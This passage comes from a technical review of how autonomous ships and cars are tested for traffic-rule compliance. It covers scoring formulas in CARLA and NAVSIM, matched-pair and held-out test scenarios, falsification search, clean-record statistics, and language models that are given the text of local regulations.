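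Woerner and colleagues also allow for exceptions. A stand-on vessel should lose no marks for changes of course or speed that normal navigation requires, such as slowing to pick up a pilot. It should also lose no marks for changes it makes once it has to act to avoid a collision, unless it turns to port for a vessel on its port side. The evaluator has to decide when the vessel has to act, so two evaluators could score the same turn differently.

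A separate safety score depends on how close the vessels came, with thresholds for a preferred distance, a minimum acceptable distance, a near miss and a collision. The evaluator can also account for the angle, because crossing ahead of a ship is more dangerous than passing behind it at the same distance. The safety score is not fully separate, because passing too close also lowers the scores for giving way and standing on. To tell whether a vessel followed the rule or merely kept its distance, an evaluator needs the individual deductions, which the software can list.

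Partial marks can also change abruptly. For a give-way vessel, the published procedure cancels the deduction for an inconspicuous manoeuvre if either the course part or the speed part of that deduction is below 30%. With the default settings, a vessel that keeps its speed and turns 13 degrees gets no deduction, while one that turns 11 degrees loses about two-thirds of its score. Woerner and colleagues consider a turn noticeable at 30 degrees or more. The procedure probably contains an error, because one of its branches can never run, so anyone using it should first check its results on simple turns.

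### A pass mark for each rule

Woerner and colleagues deliberately left the pass mark to whoever certifies the vessel. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, 2025) criticises their method for this, because a score of 70% does not show whether the behaviour is acceptable. It also points out that the method doesn't cover Rule 2, on responsibility and special circumstances, or Rule 6, on safe speed.

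Their alternative, presented at the ESREL safety conference, scores rule-following by robustness, a measure from temporal logic of the margin by which an agent complies with a rule. Scores are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and any score above 0 passes.

The formula for Rule 2 defines a region around each ship based on how well it can manoeuvre, and requires that the regions never overlap. The formula for Rule 6 requires the ship's speed to stay between the minimum needed for manoeuvring and an upper limit that falls in poor visibility, in complex traffic and near the shore. This is closer to the law than a fixed maximum speed would be. The formula for Rule 2 captures less of the law because it checks only that the ships stay apart, so a ship that departed from another rule unnecessarily could still get full marks.

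For Rule 17, they suggest boundaries based on the time left until the ships would be closest. With their example values, the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed until seven minutes remain, may then act, and must act once five minutes remain. The other ship should never come within the two-minute boundary. These boundaries include the stage when action is optional, which Krasowski and Althoff's rules leave out. But the formula uses only the seven-minute and two-minute boundaries, so a ship that first acts with four minutes left can still satisfy it.

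Pedersen and colleagues tried the method on an encounter between three ships. The tested ship meets one ship head-on, which requires a turn to starboard, and has to stand on for another that is crossing. Neither of the others gives way. The researchers compared turning to starboard directly with making a full circle first:

| Rule | Direct turn: oncoming ship | Direct turn: crossing ship | Circle first: oncoming ship | Circle first: crossing ship |
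|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, responsibility | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6, safe speed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8, avoiding action | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 14, head-on | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 15, crossing | – | −0.13 | – | 0.01 |
| 17, stand-on | – | −1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The separate scores show that the direct turn handled the oncoming ship well but the crossing ship poorly. The nine scores for that manoeuvre average 0.29, so an evaluator who applied the pass mark to the average would have passed a ship that broke four rules.

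The full circle passes everything, but two of its scores are only 0.01, and slightly larger regions around the ships would turn them into failures. Its perfect score for Rule 17 is also surprising, because a ship turning in a circle isn't holding a steady course. The ship may have begun the circle after the seven-minute boundary, when action was allowed. Pedersen and colleagues describe their settings as suggestions and plan to refine them using ship-tracking data, interviews with navigators and studies of accidents. Until then, the chosen region sizes largely determine what passes, much as a chosen pass mark would under the earlier method.

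### Combined penalties in CARLA

Driving benchmarks usually combine everything they measure into one score to rank systems. The CARLA Leaderboard multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor. In version 2.0, this factor is the product of the coefficients for every infraction. Running a red light has a coefficient of 0.7, so running three red lights leaves 0.7³, or about 34%, of the score.

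Version 2.1 instead uses:

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Each n is the number of infractions of one type and each c is its weight, which is 0.40 for a red light. CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had discovered that they could score higher by ending a run early than by finishing the route. The reason is easy to see for a car that runs one red light in every tenth of its route:

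| Route completed | Red lights run | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 3 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 60% | 6 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| 100% | 10 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

This car gets its highest score under the old formula by stopping after 30% of the route. Under the new formula, it scores higher if it continues, even though it keeps breaking the law. The new formula also deducts less for each further infraction. Running a red light lowers the score by 29% if it is the first infraction, but by only a further 8 percentage points if the car has already hit a pedestrian.

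Neither formula gives any rule strict priority. In version 2.0, running two red lights lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian. In version 2.1, it takes three red lights to lower the score more than hitting a pedestrian. Running a red light and failing to yield to an emergency vehicle carry the same penalty, so a driver who can make room for an ambulance only by crossing on red is penalized equally for crossing or waiting, whatever the local rules require.

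Version 2.1 indirectly penalises some missed exceptions. If a scenario blocks the car for four minutes, the car gets a timeout, which carries the same penalty as running a red light. A car that stays behind an obstacle instead of passing it could lose marks this way, but the timeout alone would not show whether the car misapplied the rule, failed to detect a gap or broke down.

### NAVSIM and the human driver's violations

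The second version of NAVSIM also multiplies penalties, but more severely, because a zero on any of four factors makes the whole score zero. These factors measure whether the car avoided at-fault collisions, stayed in the drivable area, drove in the right direction and obeyed traffic lights. NAVSIM multiplies them by a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort.

This scoring places the four rules above progress and comfort but does not rank the rules against one another. Once a car has run a red light, its score drops no further if it also hits another vehicle. A car that has to choose between two violations gets no credit for choosing the less serious one.

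Driving direction is the only one of these rules with a distance allowance. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the factor is 1 for less than 2 metres of wrong-way travel, 0.5 for between 2 and 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. On its own, this rule would give zero to many cars that used the opposite lane to pass a parked truck.

Cao and colleagues therefore waive a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. They give passing a static obstacle as an example. *CLOVER* (2026) states the formula:

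- If the human driver's score on a measure was 0, the agent gets 1.
- Otherwise, the agent gets its own score.

The waiver uses a person's behaviour in place of the text of the exception, which causes errors. An agent that runs a red light goes unpunished if the human driver also ran it through inattention. If the human driver waited behind an obstacle, an agent that lawfully passes it is penalised. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, warning that the waiver may hide important failures because people do not always drive safely.

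The formula also does not account for how far each driver went. If the human driver drove 7 metres in the opposite lane, his score is 0 and the agent may stay there for the whole four-second test without a penalty. If he drove 5 metres there, his score is 0.5, so the waiver does not apply and NAVSIM halves the score of an agent that exactly copies his shorter, more careful manoeuvre.

An agent that misses the exception and waits behind the obstacle loses mainly on progress, which has 5 of the 16 points in the weighted average. Its progress loss is therefore at most 31% of the score, while a false exception that the waiver does not cover loses 100%. Tuning a system to this score, like tuning it to return, discourages false exceptions more than missed ones.

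*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the waiver can also magnify a software fault. NAVSIM simulates a drive along each agent's planned path and along the human driver's recorded path. With one combination of software versions, a numerical error sent the simulated cars kilometres off the road. Because the human driver appeared to have failed too, the waiver gave nearly every agent full marks for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane.

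In this condition, a blind agent, which drove straight ahead with no information about other traffic, scored 79.6, while a replay of the human driver's path scored 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the blind agent fell to 13.3 and the human replay rose to 88.9. In a smaller test on 450 scenes, correcting the calculation returned the blind agents to the bottom of the ranking even with the waiver switched on. The numerical error was therefore the direct cause of the blind agents' undeserved marks, which they received through the waiver.

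They recommend testing blind agents and reporting how often the waiver changes a failure into a pass. A blind agent is a useful counterpart to a reference policy that knows the rules, because a score that ranks the blind agent highly cannot measure how well a driver responds to traffic. Reporting the waivers separately for each rule would also show where the benchmark relied on supposed exceptions. Writing the exceptions into the checks would be more accurate, but someone would have to formalise the law for every scene.

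### The uncertainty of a clean record

Even with good measures, an agent that breaks no rules in a test may still break them occasionally. If it breaks a rule with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of a clean record over n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If an agent has no failures in 600 encounters, the size of Krasowski and Althoff's constructed test set, the upper bound is 0.5%. For their 49 recorded encounters, it is about 6%. For the masked agents, the bound matters for collisions but not for the formal encounter rules, because compliance with those rules is proven regardless of test size.

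The trials must be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Ten agents that each face the same 600 encounters do not provide 6,000 independent trials. A bound from simulated encounters on the open sea does not apply to a busy harbour.

For a single rule, n is the number of times that rule applied. If only 20 of 600 encounters involve overtaking and the agent breaks the overtaking rule in none of them, the upper bound on its violation rate for that rule is still about 14%. An ambulance agent that correctly used all 50 of its exemptions might still miss up to 6% of later ones. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 exempt cases with no misses. If one decision in 20 falls under the exception, a random sample would need about 6,000 decisions to contain that many.

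## Which test scenarios show that an agent has learned the rule?

A random sample of driving contains few exempt cases, so a designer can construct them and pair each with an almost identical case in which the exemption does not apply.

### Matched pairs

Suppose an ambulance approaches a red light at a quiet junction. In one version of the scenario it is on an emergency call, and in the other it is returning to the garage. The road, the traffic and the ambulance's speed are the same in both. The agent can respond in four ways:

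| On a call | Returning to the garage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses on red | Waits for green | The agent applies the exception and its condition |
| Waits for green | Waits for green | It has not learned the exception, or gains too little from using it |
| Crosses on red | Crosses on red | It treats every ambulance as exempt, or ignores red lights |
| Waits for green | Crosses on red | It responds to the ambulance's status the wrong way round, perhaps because of a reversed label in the code |

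A third version, in which the agent drives an ordinary car, helps to explain why an agent crosses in both of the first two. If it stops when driving the car, it has learned that ambulances are treated differently but not when the exception applies.

An agent that crossed at random half the time would show the correct pattern in a quarter of pairs, so one correct pair is weak evidence that an agent has learned the rule. The random agent would get ten independent pairs right only about once in a million attempts.

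The Massachusetts exemption depends on five facts. A tester can start from the one combination that lets the driver pass and change one fact at a time, which takes six scenarios, including the starting one. An agent that ignores police officers, for example, would fail only the scenario in which an officer signals it to wait. This method can miss errors that appear only when two facts change together.

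When a test changes a legal fact, such as whether the agent's ambulance is on a call, nothing else that could guide the agent must change. If other cars pull over only when the ambulance is on a call, the agent might learn to cross whenever cars pull over, and would pass the test without using its own status. The traffic should therefore move identically in both versions until the agent decides whether to cross.

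At sea, a tester could replace a motor vessel approaching from the left with a yacht under sail, which reverses the duty of the agent's own motor vessel. Scenarios for the overtaking rule should differ only in how the two vessels reached their current positions, courses and speeds.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) shows the need for such pairs. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues trained a neural network that turns a camera image and a written description into steering and throttle commands. The network first imitated an automated driver in CARLA, then learned by reinforcement from checks based on the UK Highway Code. The checks covered safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

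After imitation alone, the system passed 92.9% of all checks on about 3,600 test images, but none of the checks on giving way. After reinforcement learning, the best of three variants passed 97.6% overall and every check on giving way.

That check only requires the car to start slowing down when it has to give way, so a car that braked at every crossing would always pass. The best variant does brake more in general. When driving straight, it chose to brake 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two variants, and it accelerated about 4% of the time instead of 10%.

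The system's average throttle error, measured against the automated driver, fell from 47% to 19%, so it cannot simply be braking everywhere. But the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from recognising pedestrians and how much from general caution. Showing the system the same crossings with and without a pedestrian would separate the two.

### New combinations and new maps

An agent could pass many matched pairs by memorising the right speed for every combination of vehicle and road. To test for this, a designer can leave a combination out of training. Suppose the speed limits are as follows:

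| | Motorway | City street | School road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ambulance on a call | 12 | 9 | Not in training |

The agent has driven an ambulance and has driven on school roads, but it has never driven an ambulance on a school road. If it has learned that an ambulance on a call may exceed the ordinary limit by up to 3, it should drive past the school, where the limit is 3, at more than 3 but no more than 6. If it drives at 3, it has missed the exception.

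The motorway column matters because the city street alone leaves the rule ambiguous. An ambulance limit of 9 where cars may do 6 could mean "add 3", "multiply by 1.5" or "always 9", which give limits of 6, 4.5 and 9 on the school road. Of these, only "add 3" also fits the motorway. Without that column, an agent could fail the test after drawing a reasonable conclusion from its experience.

Some legal exceptions cannot be inferred from other rules. For example, an agent could not learn the special rule for school buses in Massachusetts from any amount of experience at traffic lights. A held-out combination is therefore a fair test only if the rest of the ruleset determines the answer.

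Testing an agent on a new map does not necessarily test it on new combinations. GridDrive gives agents new random roads in every episode but does not keep any particular combination out of training. A good score there shows that an agent has not memorised a route, though it may still have memorised speed limits.

Changing the map and the combination separately helps identify why an agent fails. If it fails with a new combination on a new map, it may have misapplied the rule or just steered badly on an unfamiliar bend. Testing it with familiar combinations on the same new map would show whether it can drive there.

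### Searching for encounters that make an agent fail

Designers often cannot predict which situations an agent will get wrong. Falsification is an automated search for them. Müller and colleagues built such a search into the training of their ship agents, which had to give way in crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. It works as follows:

1. The software picks a goal for the agent's vessel and starting positions for both vessels.
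2. It proposes a series of accelerations and turns for the other vessel, then simulates the encounter with the agent's current policy.
3. If no give-way rule applied, it measures how close the encounter came to triggering one. If a rule did apply, it measures the margin by which the agent complied.
4. It adjusts the other vessel's movements to reduce this number, and stops when the agent breaks a rule or after 320 simulations.
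5. It adds the resulting encounter to a pool of 1,024, where it replaces the oldest. The agent trains on encounters drawn at random from the pool.

The two measurements in step 3 are necessary because a rule such as "if crossing, turn right" is satisfied whenever no crossing occurs. The search therefore has to create an encounter in which the rule applies before it can look for a violation. To keep the two stages in order, the software adds a large number to the score of any encounter in which no rule applied.

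Each round of training adds 16 encounters, so the whole pool changes every 64 rounds. As the agent improves, the search continues to target its current weaknesses.

The other vessel must follow the rules throughout, so the search cannot produce a violation by making it break them. When the vessels meet head-on, for example, the other vessel turns about 20 degrees to starboard, holds the new course and then returns to its old one.

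#### Results

Müller and colleagues compared ordinary training on random encounters with falsification, for which they tried three search algorithms. They trained ten agents with each method for 20 million steps. All used settings that the researchers had tuned for ordinary training, which if anything favoured the ordinary agents. They then tested every agent on 10,000 random encounters and on 10,000 encounters from the searches:

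| Measure | Ordinary training, random encounters | Falsification, random encounters | Ordinary training, searched encounters | Falsification, searched encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A give-way rule applied | 21% | 33–38% | 66% | 47–50% |
| Complied when a rule applied | 78% | 89–90% | 36% | 72–73% |
| Broke a rule, share of all encounters | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% | 42% | 13% |

On random encounters, training with falsification roughly halved the rate at which agents broke a rule when one applied. But rules applied to these agents more often, so their violations over all encounters fell only slightly. A rule applies only once the vessels have been on a collision course for a minute, which depends partly on how the agent steers. The ordinary agents may have turned away sooner. The compliance percentages are therefore calculated over different sets of encounters for different agents.

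Falsification also made the agents worse at reaching their goal. On random encounters they reached it 44–47% of the time, compared with 75% after ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to a trade-off between compliance and progress, because the agents made larger turns to avoid the other vessel. On the searched encounters, all the agents reached their goal only 26–31% of the time.

#### Are the encounters still a fair test?

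The searched encounters in the test came from the same pools that the falsification agents had trained on. The researchers drew them from all three search algorithms, all ten training runs of each and many stages of training, so each falsification agent had met only some of them. But it had trained on many similar encounters, and the ordinary agents had not. Part of the gap between 36% and 72% could come from this practice.

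This comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the search selected these encounters to make falsification agents fail. The two biases may not cancel out, so the comparison is not a precise measure of how much better the agents are at giving way.

The random encounters are better evidence. The ordinary agents had the advantage of training on encounters from the same source, but the falsification agents still complied more often when a rule applied.

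A fairer test would run a new search against each trained agent, using an algorithm that played no part in training and the same number of attempts for each agent. The result would be the share of searches that found a violation. This share measures how easily a search can make an agent break the rules, not how often the agent would break them at sea, because the search deliberately looks for scenarios that cause violations. For the same reason, the 3/n bound for a clean record does not apply.

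### Constructed and recorded scenarios

Constructed scenarios can cover whatever the designer wants. For *Driving with Regulation*, a study of road law, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 short descriptions of driving situations for each of Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. Each set covered every category in the local regulations and included 20 hard cases, which involved rules peculiar to the region or at least three rules at once. One example is a school bus at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

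Recordings contain only situations that actually occurred, and Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 suitable encounters in theirs, compared with the 2,000 they constructed. However, recordings have realistic positions and speeds, and they include combinations that a designer might not think of.

It is less clear whether constructed or recorded scenarios are harder. Constructed encounters were much harder for Krasowski and Althoff's ships, but recorded scenes were harder for DriveReg, the system built by Cai and colleagues. DriveReg judged the legality of manoeuvres correctly in 98% of cases in the ordinary written scenarios and 99% in the hard ones, but in only 91–95% in 140 real scenes. The written scenarios state the relevant facts, while in the real scenes the system has to find them in a camera image. Some of its errors came from mistaking a solid line for a broken one.

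A designer can also change one detail of a traffic recording, as Huang and colleagues did when they added no-overtaking signs to motorway traffic. Running each recording with and without the sign would give a matched pair of scenarios with realistic traffic.

#### Traffic that reacts

When a test replays recorded traffic, the other vehicles repeat the movements they made in response to the original driver, whatever the agent does. A ship that gave way in the recording will do so again even if the agent has already turned, and a car may drive into the back of an agent that brakes lawfully. Vehicles in constructed scenarios can also fail to react to the agent.

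Reactive traffic avoids this, but if the other ship always gives way when it should, the test can't show whether the agent, as the stand-on vessel, would act to prevent a collision. Testing Rule 17 therefore requires two matched crossings, one in which the other ship gives way and one in which it holds its course. The agent should keep its course and speed throughout the first. In the second, it should act, but only once it is apparent that the other ship is not giving way.

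Some researchers use self-play, in which copies of the same agent control all the vehicles. The traffic then reacts to the agent, but every driver shares the same habits, including any wrong ones. For example, if all of them treat the larger vehicle as having right of way, they may never collide, although the law contains no such rule. Testing the agent with other kinds of driver would expose the mistake.

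### Changing the rules after training

Laws differ between places and change over time. Sovrano and colleagues kept each simulator's observations and actions the same under all three rulesets, partly to make the results comparable. If each ruleset needed different inputs, the agent's network would also differ, and a lower score under the Hard ruleset could be due to the rules or the network.

When the ruleset changes, the agent cannot tell which one is in force. If an ambulance may cross on red under one ruleset but not the other, and the agent observes the same things under both, it will behave the same way and be wrong under one of them. Its score immediately after a change therefore mostly measures how much the two rulesets agree.

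Continuing to train the agent under the new rules is more informative, because testers can record how much experience it needs to correct its behaviour and whether it forgets rules that stayed the same. This test measures retraining, which may not happen once an agent is in use. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, notes that developers usually prevent deployed models from learning further.

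It probably also matters whether the rule becomes stricter or looser. If a speed limit falls, the agent's old speed immediately earns penalties. But if a new exemption lets ambulances pass red lights, stopping at them still earns no penalty, so the agent can discover the change only by trying something it has learned to avoid.

#### From Boston to Singapore

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) moved simulated drivers from Boston, where traffic keeps right, to Singapore, where it keeps left. Drivers that had learned by imitating people in Boston reached their goal in 42% of the Singapore scenarios. Further reinforcement learning on Boston's roads helped somewhat. Reinforcement learning on a map of Singapore raised success to between 87% and 94%, depending on the training stage tested. The Singapore training used a billion simulated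 steps.

The agents got 1 point for reaching their goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. They weren't penalized for driving on the wrong side, yet the retrained agents could adopt the local side. In one example, agents from Singapore kept left in Boston and two of them collided head-on. After retraining on Boston's roads, all the vehicles in that scenario kept right. The agents had learned to follow the convention where it helped them reach their goals safely, so a rule that doesn't help with this, such as stopping at a red light on an empty road, would need its own penalty.

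The experiment also changed the road layout along with the driving side, so the failure rates can't be attributed to either change alone. Before retraining, vehicles left the road in 36% of the Singapore runs and collided in about 4%. Unfamiliar roads might be the main reason so many vehicles left the road, but driving on the wrong side could also have contributed, since vehicles that drifted to the wrong side in the Boston example ended up off the road too.

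*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) tests a change of map and a change of traffic norms separately. The first experiment moves a trained simulated pedestrian to a new map with similar traffic, and another moves it to traffic where drivers yield more. The pedestrian's behaviour changed markedly after further training in the new traffic. Vehicles there were also slower and fewer, so the stronger yielding may not have caused all of the change.

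### Giving the agent the text of the rule

DriveReg searches local regulations for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which judges whether each possible manoeuvre is lawful and safe. The system therefore does not have to infer the law from penalties, and it can judge the same manoeuvre differently in different cities. In one test scene, it correctly judged a right turn on red to be illegal in Singapore, although such turns are often legal in the United States.

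Cai and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the language model they used, with and without the text of the regulations. The text raised its accuracy in judging legality from 91% to 93% in the ordinary written scenarios and from 86% to 95% in the hard ones, where general knowledge of driving was least likely to be enough. The complete system, which also guides the model's reasoning, reached the 98% and 99% reported above.

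*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested models that interpret images on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving in six countries. The questions do not name the country, so a model has to work it out from clues such as road signs and number plates. To help remove questions that did not depend on local law, the researchers kept each scene fixed and substituted the rules of other countries.

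The models answered with and without the relevant rule. Three of them also answered with the image removed:

| Model | Image only | Image and rule | Rule only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 77.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 77.7% | 64.6% |

All three models did better with the rule and no image than with the image and no rule. They can evidently answer many questions without the image, so the scores overstate how well they apply a rule to a scene. Ma and colleagues note that cautious answers, such as slowing down or yielding, are often plausible without a detailed understanding of the scene. Such answers could inflate scores here, much as constant braking could in the checks that Dagda and colleagues used.

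Neither study tests learning from penalties. DriveReg uses existing language models, while Ma and colleagues trained two models, each to imitate the answers it had given when shown the rule. Neither study tests a model's driving, either. DriveReg ran in a car in Los Angeles while a person drove, and Ma and colleagues' models only answered questions.

Ma and colleagues also gave the models rules that did not match the scene. Accuracy fell noticeably, and the researchers see this as a weakness because the models followed the text without checking whether it applied. But after a change in the law, a system should follow the text it is given.

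The two trained models did nearly as well without the rule as with it, or better, and a wrong rule affected them less. Such a model might also keep applying the old law when given a correct new rule. Testing this would require the law itself to change, so that the supplied text correctly contradicts what the model learned in training.
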